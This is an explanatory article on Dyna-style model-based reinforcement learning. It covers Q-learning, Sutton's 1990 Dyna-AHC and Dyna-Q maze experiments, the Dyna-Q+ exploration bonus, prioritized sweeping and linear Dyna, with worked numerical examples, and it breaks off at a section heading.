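# Dyna-style planning with learned models

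## Learning from experience and planning with a model

Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990 as a design for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. A Dyna agent acts in its real environment and uses what happens there both to improve its rule for choosing actions and to train a model that predicts what the environment will do next. It then runs the model to produce simulated experience and learns from that too. This can help because real experience is often slow or expensive to collect, while simulated experience requires only computation. How much it helps depends on the model's accuracy, since a learned model is wrong in places and the agent learns from those errors as well.

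### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, introduces the problem with an example. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. The agent sees its reward and next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer.

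The standard formal version of this setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A transition records the state, action, reward, and next state for one step of the process. Real experience consists of transitions that the agent observed in the actual environment, while simulated experience consists of transitions that a model generated.

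A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and it may include some randomness. The quantity that the agent tries to maximize is the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues say it can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

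V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Q is more convenient for choosing actions because the agent can take the available action with the highest value. An agent that has only V also needs a way to predict where each action leads.

### Learning values from transitions

The Q function of the best possible policy, Q⋆, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

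Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If the transition rule and the rewards are known, a computer can find these values without acting in the environment. It starts from any guess, uses this relationship to recompute the value of every action in every state, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ.

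Usually nobody has the transition rule. Q-learning gets by without it, by putting one observed transition in place of the average:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the current estimate and a target based on the latest transition. The target is partly an estimate because it contains Q(s′, a′). Updating one value estimate toward a target that contains another is called bootstrapping.

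Murphy works through an example small enough to do by hand. Three squares, S1, S2 and S3, stand in a column with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and every estimate starts at zero. In the first episode the agent wanders before stepping down out of S3, so Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second episode it walks straight down from S1. The move from S1 to S2 produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so Q(S1, down) stays at 0. The move from S2 to S3 produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so Q(S2, down) becomes 0.9. Q(S1, down) reaches its correct value, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, only in the third episode.

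That third walk was unnecessary. By the end of the second episode, the agent had seen that going down from S1 leads to S2 and gives no reward, and its table held 0.9 for the next move. Replaying the S1 transition from memory or simulating it with a model would have produced 0.81 without another step in the environment. A planning update uses simulated experience to change the policy or value function, so the agent can make such calculations before it revisits the state.

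Q-learning can recycle transitions this way because it is off-policy: the update is valid whichever policy produced the transition. When the agent keeps its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers the learning rate suitably, the estimates converge to Q⋆. This guarantee does not hold in general for neural networks. An update to one state changes the network's output for others, and bootstrapping can then feed an error back into its own target. Murphy describes a classic seven-state example in which every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere, yet the parameters of the value estimate grow without limit. The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a different policy, a mixture known as the deadly triad, which is normally present in Dyna with neural networks too.

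Experience replay is the simplest way to reuse real data. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for further updates, so it learns from each transition many times. Random sampling also breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions, which makes neural network training more stable. Replay needs no learned model, which makes it a natural alternative to Dyna. Both methods use computation to learn more from the same real data, but a replay buffer can return only transitions that occurred.

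Q-learning also has to find the action with the highest value at every update, which is easy with four joystick directions and hard with the continuous torques of a robot arm. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by training two components. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network that outputs an action or a distribution over actions. The critic is a value function trained by temporal-difference learning. In the basic version, the critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s) after each step. A positive result means that the action led to a better outcome than the critic predicted, so the update makes that action more probable, while a negative result makes it less probable. Errors in the critic therefore affect the actor, which matters once the critic evaluates some states generated by a model.

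### Why real experience is scarce

Methods that learn without a model use a great many transitions. Murphy gives the example of Rainbow, a strong learner for Atari video games, which needs millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play at normal speed, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs less real experience to reach a given performance. Atari-100k, a common test of sample efficiency, allows the agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games.

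Collecting real experience in a video game mostly takes time. A physical robot cannot be sped up, wears out, and can break something while its policy is still bad. A learner that deals with customers or patients cannot try an action a million times. If a fast and exact simulator already exists, real steps are quick and easy to collect, so there is much less reason to learn a model.

A model can help with scarcity because it learns even from transitions that teach the value function little. In the column of squares, the agent's early moves all earned zero reward and left the Q table unchanged, but the model could still learn from each one where the move led. Murphy also cites a theoretical result that learning an environment's dynamics takes fewer samples than learning a policy. However, if the agent fits the model once to a fixed set of data and then plans, the policy may lead the model into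 states that the data never covered, where its predictions are unreliable. The standard remedy is to alternate between collecting data, refitting the model and planning, so that the improving policy gathers data where the model now needs to be accurate.

### What a model returns

A world model, or model for short, is a learned predictor of the next state or observation, and usually the reward, given the current state and an action. Models differ in the form of their predictions. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) explain two of the forms with a pair of dice. A distribution model of their sum gives every total from 2 to 12 with its probability. A sample model gives a single total, such as 9, drawn according to those probabilities. A third form, the expectation model, would give the average, 7.

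*Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) describes the tradeoffs of each form. A full distribution over next states can be too large to learn. A sample model is more practical, but its output is random, so a planner has to sample repeatedly to estimate what might happen. An expectation model is compact and deterministic, but it describes the distribution only in part. The missing information can matter because the average outcome may be impossible. The average roll of a die is 3.5, and a robot that turns left or right at a fork with equal probability has an average position inside the wall.

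*Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that planning with an expectation model must update state values V rather than action values Q, because the Q-learning target contains a maximum. Suppose that a coin toss determines the next state and the agent sees the result before it acts. One action is worth 1 after heads and 0 after tails, and the other action is the reverse. The agent can always choose correctly, so the true value before the toss is 1. But an expectation model predicts the average of the two states, where both actions look worth 0.5 if Q is linear in the state's features, so the maximum is only 0.5. State values that are linear in those features avoid this problem because the value of the average state equals the average of the values. The paper leaves neural networks, which are not linear, to future work.

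### Background planning and decision-time planning

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, which McGill University (2026) teaches from, planning is any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. The two main styles of planning differ in when the agent uses the model.

In decision-time planning, the agent searches through the model to choose one action for its current state, and it usually discards the values it computed along the way. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known example with a learned model. It encodes its observations in a compressed internal form, predicts rewards and future states in that form, and runs a tree search over the predictions before every move. PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, uses a set of neural networks to score candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the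 best sequence, and then plans again from the resulting state. Decision-time planning suits changing goals because the agent can use the same model with a new reward function immediately. It is also slow. With four actions to choose from, there are about a million possible ten-step sequences, so practical systems sample or prune them.

In background planning, of which Dyna is the classic example, the agent uses its model before it faces a decision. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as continually improving a stored value estimate using simulated experience, often for many states far from the current one. When the agent has to act, it consults the stored estimate.

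Murphy reserves the name Dyna for agents whose policy trains on both real and simulated data, but in a table of later systems he uses "Dyna" as a label for background planning in general. The broad sense is more useful for comparing systems across three decades. In this sense, a system is Dyna-style if a learned model generates experience for updating a policy or value function. PETS does not meet this definition. MuZero is a borderline case. It trains its policy and value networks toward the results of its searches, so the model affects what the agent learns. But the training examples start from states the agent actually visited, and the imagined transitions inside the search tree are never themselves used as training data.

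Neither style is always better. Alver and Precup first compared simple table-based versions of the two: a decision-time planner that improves a fixed starting policy by a single step, and a form of Dyna that plans until its values stop changing. Planning to convergence produces a policy that scores at least as well in the model as the single-step policy. If the model ranks the two policies correctly, the converged policy is also at least as good in the real environment. They prove that if the model ranks them in the wrong order, the single-step policy is at least as good there. They also point out that ranking policies correctly gets harder as their number grows, because each additional policy adds comparisons that the model can get wrong.

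In Alver and Precup's illustrative experiments with neural networks, modern decision-time planners matched or beat background planners, both while learning a task and when transferring to a new one. One of the reasons they give is that the decision-time agents updated their value estimates only from real experience.

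## The original Dyna algorithms of 1990

The first Dyna agents stored everything they learned in tables and navigated mazes of a few dozen squares. They are small enough that a reader can follow each update, and later neural systems use the same components.

### One process for learning, planning and reacting

Sutton wanted a single program that could learn by trial and error, plan ahead with a model, and react, meaning that it would have an action ready in any situation without stopping to deliberate. In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) proposed a process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. Dynamic programming methods compute optimal values from a known model by repeated Bellman updates. A Dyna agent approximates this computation with a model that it is still learning.

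Dyna combined existing ideas. Sutton's short summary of the work, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, credits Paul Werbos with the general idea of building AI systems that approximate dynamic programming, which Werbos had argued for in 1987. Several researchers had also reported results from giving a reinforcement learner a world model to plan with, including Whitehead and Ballard in 1989 and Sutton and Andrew Barto in 1981. Barto, Sutton and Watkins had recently shown how the learning rule of an earlier pole-balancing program fits into the framework of dynamic programming.

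*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Dyna the first explicit statement of the claim that learned models improve sample efficiency. Sutton lists forerunners, so Dyna probably deserves credit more for stating the idea clearly than for originating it. It made the idea clear by using one update rule for both real and simulated experience.

### The loop of Dyna-AHC

Sutton named his first architecture Dyna-AHC after the adaptive heuristic critic, an early actor-critic method that he had developed with colleagues. In *Integrated Architectures* it goes by the name Dyna-PI, for policy iteration, the form of dynamic programming that it approximates. Policy iteration estimates the values of the current policy, improves the policy with those values, and repeats. Dyna-AHC does both at once, a little at a time. It has a table of state values V, a policy and a world model, and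 it runs the following loop:

1. Decide whether this step will use the real environment or the model.
2. Pick a state s. In a real step this has to be the agent's current state, but in a simulated step it can be any state.
3. Choose an action a with the policy.
4. Carry out the action in the environment, or query the model, and obtain a reward r and a next state s′.
5. If the step was real, train the model on this transition.
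6. Move V(s) toward r + γV(s′).
7. Make action a more probable in state s if r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive, and less probable if it is negative.
8. Go back to step 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are ordinary actor-critic updates that work the same way whether the transition came from the environment or from the model. An agent that took only real steps would be a trial-and-error learner, while one that took only simulated steps would be a planner. Only step 5 depends on the source of the transition, because training the model on its own predictions would not reveal any errors in them.

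The agent never has to wait for planning before it acts, because the policy always specifies an action for the current state. Planning updates that policy in the background, and the agent can stop planning after any update and resume later without losing work.

### Dyna-Q

Sutton built a second architecture, Dyna-Q, on Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in 1989. Dyna-Q needs one table instead of Dyna-AHC's two because Q(s, a) supplies both the values and the policy. The value of a state is the value of its best action, which the agent normally takes. The version below follows *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. K is the number of planning updates per real step.

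```
start with Q(s, a) = 0 everywhere and an empty Model

for every real step:
    s  = current state
    a  = usually the action with the highest Q(s, a),
         occasionally a random action
    take action a, observe reward r and next state s'

    Q(s, a) += η [ r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a) ]      # learn directly
    Model(s, a) = (r, s')                              # update the model

    K times:                                           # plan
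        x  = a random state visited before
        b  = a random action tried before in x
        (r, y) = Model(x, b)
        Q(x, b) += η [ r + γ max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, b) ]
```

Without the model update and the inner loop, this algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. The model is a simple table that stores the last observed outcome of each action in each state and returns it during planning. In a deterministic environment, trying an action once in a state makes that entry exact. If an action has several possible outcomes, the table holds only the latest one, so a random environment needs a model that estimates probabilities instead.

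The planner chooses what to simulate, a step called search control, by sampling at random from the states and actions the agent has already tried. It therefore never queries the model about an action for which the model has no data, a safeguard that later systems with neural models gave up.

### How one-step updates replace a deep search

Sutton called the planning half of Dyna relaxation planning. Optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation in every state, but while the agent is learning, most of its values do not. Relaxation planning repeatedly picks a state, looks only one action ahead, and adjusts the state's value to fit the values of its neighbors. Once every state's value fits, the values are the same as those an arbitrarily deep search would find.

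For example, an agent walks right along a corridor of five cells, from cell 1 to the goal at cell 5. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and all values start at 0. The first three moves earn no reward and lead to cells with value 0, so their updates change nothing. The last move earns the reward, so the value of moving right from cell 4 becomes 1.

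After that single trip, the model can predict the result of each of the four moves. Suppose the planner now simulates the move from cell 3. The model returns a reward of 0 and cell 4 as the next state, so the new value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Simulating the move from cell 2 gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and simulating the move from cell 1 gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The table compares this with an agent that does not plan.

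| Value of moving right | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip, no planning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two trips, no planning | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three trips, no planning | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Four trips, no planning | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One trip, then planning | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A conventional search from cell 1 would have to look four moves ahead. With two moves available in each cell, there are 16 sequences of that length, and only one reaches the goal. The planner needed three updates because each one reused the value the previous update had stored in the table. It also found the right value for every cell, whereas the search would have produced an answer only for cell 1.

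The saving is larger when outcomes are uncertain. If each of the two moves could have two different results, a four-step search would have to cover 256 possible paths, while a single update would still involve only one action and its immediate results. Sutton gives this as a reason to prefer dynamic programming for learned models, which are likely to be uncertain.

Three updates were enough only because they ran backward from the goal. Sweeping forward through cells 1, 2 and 3 would have taken seven, because information about the goal would move back only one cell per sweep. Drawing at random from the four stored moves, as Dyna-Q does, takes 12 updates on average. Prioritized sweeping, a later method, orders the updates better.

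Sutton (1991), in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, states the general guarantee that the actions and values eventually become optimal, no matter how extensive a search the problem would otherwise require. Like the guarantee for Q-learning, this one applies when values are stored in tables, and the result is optimal only for the model. If the model includes a corridor that does not exist, planning still converges to the best policy for the model, but that policy may fail in the real environment.

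### The maze experiment

Sutton's main demonstration used a grid of 6 by 9 squares, some of them barriers, with a fixed start and a fixed goal. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and a move into a barrier or the outer wall left it where it was. Entering the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. Every other move earned 0. The agent did not know the layout, the effects of its moves or the rewards in advance.

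Sutton ran Dyna-AHC with 0, 10 and 100 planning steps per real step and averaged 100 runs of each. All three versions shortened their trips over time, and the two that planned did so much faster. With 100 planning steps, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

By the middle of the second trip, the agent without planning had still learned only the final move into the goal, which it picked up on the first trip, just as in the corridor. The agent with 100 planning steps had also learned only that move on its first trip, but by the middle of the second, planning had built a policy covering much of the maze while the agent was still wandering near the start. By the end of that trip, the policy reached almost back to the start.

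*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* repeats the experiment with Dyna-Q, averaging over 30 runs. Without planning, the agent took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. With 5 planning updates per step it took about five trips, and with 50 it took three, so most of the benefit came from the first 5 updates.

The first trip to the goal took about 1,700 steps regardless of how much the agent planned. Until the agent reaches the goal, every reward and every value in its table is 0, so every planning update computes 0 again. An agent with 50 updates per step makes almost 85,000 of them on that first trip without changing any value. Once the agent has found a reward, planning updates the rest of the table very efficiently, but in this form it does not help the agent find the reward.

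The learning curves also show progress per trip rather than per unit of computation. An agent with 100 planning steps does 101 updates for each one that the plain learner does. This is worthwhile if real experience is scarce and computation is plentiful, as Dyna assumes. The plain learner is also a weak baseline because it passes each reward back by only one step. Methods that pass a reward back over several real steps would learn more than a single move from the first trip, without a model. The experiment shows that planning greatly speeds up one-step learning in a small maze, but an equally large gap should not be expected with stronger learners.

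### A blocked path and a new shortcut

In a fixed maze with predictable moves, everything the model has recorded is correct. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* lists three reasons a model can be wrong: the environment is random and the agent has seen too few samples, a function approximator such as a neural network has generalized badly, or the environment has changed since the agent last observed it. Sutton tested the third in 1990 by changing the maze partway through a run.

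Sutton compared three agents, each with 10 planning steps per real step: Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q, and Dyna-Q+, a variant of Dyna-Q with an extra reward for actions the agent has not tried for a long time. In the blocking experiment, the maze had a short path from start to goal for the first 1,000 steps. He then closed that path, opened a longer one elsewhere, and let the agents continue for 2,000 steps. He averaged the results over 50 runs.

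All three agents found the short path, Dyna-Q+ significantly sooner than the others. After the change, both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path, though it took them about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward.

Step 3 of the Dyna-AHC loop probably explains the failure. Dyna-AHC's policy chooses actions in both real and simulated experience, and after 1,000 steps it strongly favored the old route. The agent therefore seldom tried anything else, even in simulation. The Dyna-Q agents chose random actions when planning, so they kept revising the values of all four moves. However, *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports that all three agents eventually find the new opening, including the actor-critic one, now called Dyna-AC. Since the two accounts conflict, the result is weak evidence that actor-critic planners adapt badly in general.

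In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was available for the first 3,000 steps, and all three agents learned it. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the long one open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut and began to collect rewards faster, while the other two agents kept taking the long path and collected rewards at the same rate as before.

### Why optimistic errors correct themselves

The old model was too optimistic in the blocking experiment, where it predicted a way through that didn't exist, and too pessimistic in the shortcut experiment.

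Suppose a wall goes up between cells 3 and 4 after the agent has learned the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The model still predicts that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, and the agent tries that move because its value is high. The agent hits the wall, stays in cell 3 and immediately records the new outcome in its model. An optimistic error like this one leads the agent to try the move that the model predicts wrongly, and trying it once reveals the error.

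The values take longer to correct than the model. Moving right from cell 3 now leads back to cell 3, so the target for that move is 0.9 times the value of cell 3. The first update lowers the move's value only from 0.9 to 0.81. Cell 3 and the cells before it need many more updates before the old route no longer looks attractive. Planning can do most of these without further bumps. In Sutton's maze the agent also had to discover the new opening, which was not in its model. The old route no longer led to reward, so its values fell and the agent wandered behind the barrier until it came across the opening.

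A pessimistic error in the model can go uncorrected. The agent once tried to move up from cell 1 and hit a wall, so the model predicts that this move earns nothing and leads back to cell 1. The move's value is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, which is less than the 0.729 for moving right. Then a door opens in that wall, leading directly to the goal, and the true value of moving up becomes 1. The agent keeps moving right, which works as well as before, so no real experience contradicts the model. Every planning update on the upward move returns 0.656 again, so more planning only reinforces the old route.

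Occasional random actions would soon reveal a door right beside the usual path, but they are much less useful when the change is several moves away. If an agent acts at random 10% of the time and has four moves to choose from, it has a 2.5% chance of taking any particular move against its policy. The chance of five such moves in a row is about one in 100 million.

### The exploration bonus of Dyna-Q+

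Dyna-Q+ deals with this by treating old information as doubtful. For every state and action it keeps a count τ of the real time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state. It then adds a bonus to the reward in the update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + κ√τ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The small constant κ sets the strength of the bonus. Because of the square root, the bonus grows quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 10κ after 100 steps and 100κ after 10,000. In the corridor, moving up from cell 1 becomes more attractive than moving right once the bonus exceeds the difference between 0.729 and 0.656. If κ is 0.01, this happens after 54 steps, ignoring the small bonuses on the moves to the right. The agent then tries the upward move and finds the door.

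The bonus goes into the value table, and planning passes it back from state to state like any other reward. A neglected action on the far side of the maze therefore raises the values of the squares that lead to it, so the agent can travel a long way to test it. If the bonus affected only the choice of action in the current state, the agent would have no reason to travel to distant neglected actions.

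For the same purpose, Sutton let the Dyna-Q agents simulate actions they had never tried. The model initially predicted that each of these actions would give no reward and leave the state unchanged. This default is pessimistic, but adding the bonus allows planning to direct the agent to untried actions too. That may also be why Dyna-Q+ learned the original routes faster than plain Dyna-Q, before the maze changed.

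The bonus grows even for moving into a wall that has always been solid, so the agent keeps wasting steps testing it. During the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, Dyna-Q+ collected rewards at a slightly lower rate than plain Dyna-Q, and Sutton notes that it will eventually do worse in a static environment. The right value of κ depends on how often the world changes, which the agent does not know. Sutton suggested that a second learning process could adjust κ, but did not test one.

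In 1990 the Dyna-Q+ bonus was part of the update rule itself, with no separate rule for real experience. The textbook version, in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, adds the bonus only to simulated experience, so direct learning uses the rewards that the agent actually received. The chapter also lets Dyna-Q+, but not plain Dyna-Q, simulate actions that the agent has not tried. Its comparison of the two agents therefore combines the effects of the bonus and the default entries for untried actions. Sutton's original comparison comes closer to testing the bonus alone.

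### Outdated models in neural networks

One advantage of a table in a changing world is that the agent can record a new wall by overwriting one entry, leaving the others intact. A neural network has no separate entries, so new training can disturb its predictions elsewhere.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested a neural version of Dyna-Q on this problem. The task was a variant of mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. After the agent learned the task, the rewards changed in one region, and the agent's new experience came only from there. A good model-based agent should combine the new rewards with what it has already learned about the rest of the environment. Neural Dyna-Q struggled to do so, even with the best settings tested. Its reward model was losing accuracy at a second goal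 that the agent no longer visited, and with longer training the model forgot the reward there completely.

Keeping all the old data in the replay buffer prevents this kind of forgetting, but the buffer then holds contradictory old and new transitions from the changed region, and the old ones interfere with the model's learning. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a buffer that discards old transitions only when they lie close to newly observed ones, which resembles overwriting a single entry in a table. With this buffer, a deep version of Dyna-Q adapted to local changes in reward, as did PlaNet, which plans at decision time, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy on rollouts from its model.

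These repairs help the model use a change once the agent has observed it, but they do not prompt the agent to explore for changes. A neural Dyna agent could therefore still miss a shortcut, as plain Dyna-Q did in 1990.

### The limits Sutton stated

Sutton called his results "clearly limited in many ways". The mazes were small enough that the agent could use tables and explore every state. The agent always knew which state it was in, whereas a robot with a camera has to infer this from images. Search control was random, and every task ended at a goal. His results suggested that Dyna-Q was easier to adapt to changing environments than Dyna-AHC, but he wanted further experiments before drawing firm conclusions about the two.

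He regarded these as limits of the experiments and saw nothing in the architecture that would prevent wider use. But replacing the tables proved harder than swapping one component for another. He acknowledged that the convergence theory justifying relaxation planning did not directly cover neural networks or other function approximators, which larger problems required. In 1991 Sutton wrote that tasks too large for a table would have to rely on supervised learning methods, whose capabilities "remain a significant limitation of the approach".

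## Which states to simulate, and what a model adds to stored experience

Sutton's first Dyna agents randomly chose which states to simulate. This worked in a maze of a few dozen squares, but in a large maze most random updates recompute a value that is already consistent with those of neighboring states. Researchers therefore tried early on to improve search control, the choice of which states to simulate. That choice also bears on the more basic question of whether an agent needs a learned model at all when it can replay stored transitions.

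### The cost of choosing at random

In the corridor, three planning updates were enough after the first trip because they went to cells 3, 2 and 1 in that order. A planner that draws at random from the four stored moves has to draw the same three in the same order, and any other draws in between are useless. At first, only drawing cell 3 helps, because cell 4 already has its correct value and cells 1 and 2 still lead to cells worth 0. The chance of drawing cell 3 is 1 in 4, so it takes four draws on average. Cells 2 and 1 then take four more each, for an average total of 12.

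Random choice wastes more updates as the route gets longer. With n stored moves between the start and the goal, working backward from the goal takes n − 1 updates, while picking moves at random takes n(n − 1) on average. For a route of 100 moves, that is 99 updates compared with 9,900. The difference is larger in a real maze, because random choice also picks from the wrong turns the agent has stored.

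### Prioritized sweeping

*Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) and *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (Peng and Williams, 1993) independently introduced ways to get the backward order without knowing the map. The two methods are so similar that both are now called prioritized sweeping.

The agent keeps two extra things for every state. One is a list of its predecessors, the states from which some action has led to it. The other is a priority, which starts at zero. After each real transition the agent updates its model and moves the state it has just left to the top of a queue. It then repeats four steps, given here as Kaelbling and colleagues describe them:

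1. Take the state s with the highest priority and reset its priority to zero.
2. Recompute V(s) from the model, as the value of the best action averaged over that action's possible outcomes.
3. Note the size of the change in V(s), written Δ.
4. Raise the priority of each predecessor to Δ times the probability that its action leads to s, unless its priority is already higher.

The agent stops when the queue is empty or it has used up its allowance of updates.

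In the corridor, the move into the goal changes the value of cell 4 from 0 to 1, so Δ is 1. Cell 3 is the only known predecessor of cell 4, and its move always succeeds, so it enters the queue with priority 1. Its value becomes 0.9, which puts cell 2 in the queue with priority 0.9, and updating cell 2 adds cell 1 in the same way. Cell 1 has no predecessors, so the queue is empty after three more updates, one each for cells 3, 2 and 1.

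A state's priority estimates how much updating it could change its value. If moving right from cell 3 worked only half the time, a change of 1 in cell 4's value could change cell 3's value by at most 0.5, or slightly less after discounting, and cell 3 would enter the queue with priority 0.5. When a real transition matches the model's prediction, Δ is close to zero and the planner returns to the other states in the queue, which may be far from the agent. In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the method, Moore and Atkeson compare it to A*, a search algorithm that also keeps a queue of places to look at next, ordered by how promising they are.

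### What better search control saves

Kaelbling and colleagues compared Q-learning, Dyna and prioritized sweeping on a maze of 3,277 squares. All three agents treated every unvisited square as if it were a goal. This optimism gives planning nonzero values to propagate from the start, whereas Sutton's agent had only zeros to propagate until it first reached the reward.

| Method | Real steps before convergence | Updates before convergence | Updates per real step |
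|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 | 1 |
| Dyna | 62,000 | 3,055,000 | 49 |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 | 36 |

Dyna reached the best policy with about a ninth of Q-learning's real experience but needed nearly six times as many updates. Prioritized sweeping took about half as many real steps as Dyna and a third as many updates. The last column is calculated from the other two. Both planners could make up to 200 updates per step, but prioritized sweeping made fewer because its queue was often empty. Dyna's average was also low, and the survey doesn't explain why, so the saving in updates is less certain than the saving in steps. The updates also require different amounts of computation, because prioritized sweeping considers every action in a state, whereas Q-learning considers only one.

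In a harder test, Moore and Atkeson's agents had to find the shortest path for a rod that can slide and turn among obstacles, a problem with up to 15,000 discrete states. With 100 updates per step, prioritized sweeping converged after 14,000 real steps and 330 seconds of computing, while a Dyna agent with the same optimism about unknown states took 55,000 steps and 1,500 seconds. With 2,000 updates per step, Dyna closed most of the gap in real steps, taking 21,000, but it needed 2,900 seconds of computing. Prioritized sweeping barely improved, to 13,500 steps, because 100 well-chosen updates per step had already extracted almost everything the data contained.

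Prioritized sweeping has less of an advantage over Dyna when outcomes are random. In a maze of 4,528 states where half of the agent's moves did not go as intended, prioritized sweeping needed 200,000 steps and optimistic Dyna needed 310,000. However well an agent chooses which states to simulate, it still needs repeated trials to estimate the probability of each outcome.

### Linear Dyna

Prioritized sweeping as described so far needs a table, because it has to look up the predecessors of a particular state. But a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2008) adapted Dyna to such problems by describing each state with a list of numbers called a feature vector, φ. A feature might be 1 when the car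 is in a certain range of positions and speeds and 0 otherwise. The agent applies what it learns about one state to other states that share its features.

For a fixed policy, everything the agent learns is linear in these features. The value of a state is θᵀφ, a weighted sum with one weight per feature. The model consists of a matrix F and a vector b. This is an expectation model, which predicts an average next feature vector of Fφ and an average reward of bᵀφ. The planning update is ordinary temporal-difference learning with the model's predictions put in:

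θ ← θ + η [ bᵀφ + γ θᵀFφ − θᵀφ ] φ

A natural worry is that the result will depend on which feature vectors the planner simulates. An approximate value function usually cannot satisfy the Bellman equation in every state, so it fits best wherever the agent makes the most updates, and some choices make the weights diverge. Sutton and colleagues proved that linear Dyna escapes this. Because the model and the values are linear in the same features, one set of weights can bring the bracketed error to zero for every feature vector at once:

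θ = (I − γFᵀ)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix. Search control affects only how fast the planner gets there, as long as the simulated vectors between them cover every direction in the feature space.

The proof requires, roughly, that the model F not stretch feature vectors. In the paper's terms, its numerical radius (the largest value of xᵀFx over vectors x of length 1) must be at most 1. The reason is clear from a model with a single feature, where the reward equals the feature, the feature starts at 1, and γ is 0.9. If F is 0.5, the feature halves at every step and the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, the correct discounted sum. If F is 1.2, the predicted rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so the true sum is infinite and the updates diverge. The formula gives −12.5, even though every reward is positive. Sutton and colleagues also analyze a second update rule, the residual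 gradient, which converges whenever the inverse in the formula exists. In this example it would converge to −12.5, so convergence alone does not show that a model is sound.

These results make prioritized sweeping possible without a table. When the weight of feature i changes, the planner looks in F for the features that tend to lead to feature i and simulates each of them alone. The theorem allows this even if no real state consists of just that one feature. In a test on a random chain of 98 states described by 25 features, the linear Dyna agents generally learned the values of a fixed policy faster than temporal-difference learning without a model. On mountain car, only one of the three linear Dyna agents did. That agent used McMahan and Gordon's version of prioritized sweeping, which puts the state just visited in the queue instead of its predecessors. When it also had to learn a policy,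 it improved faster than a model-free learner at first but had no clear advantage in the second half of the experiment.

The theory is weaker for this second task. An agent that chooses actions needs a separate F and b for each action. The proof then covers evaluating any one policy whose combined model is stable, but it does not show that the agent will keep finding better policies.

Another theorem in the paper shows that if F and b are the best linear fit to a set of recorded transitions, planning converges to the same weights that least-squares temporal-difference learning, an existing method, computes directly from those transitions. This weakens the case for models, because for this task the model adds nothing to the final answer that the data did not already provide.

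### Replay as a form of planning

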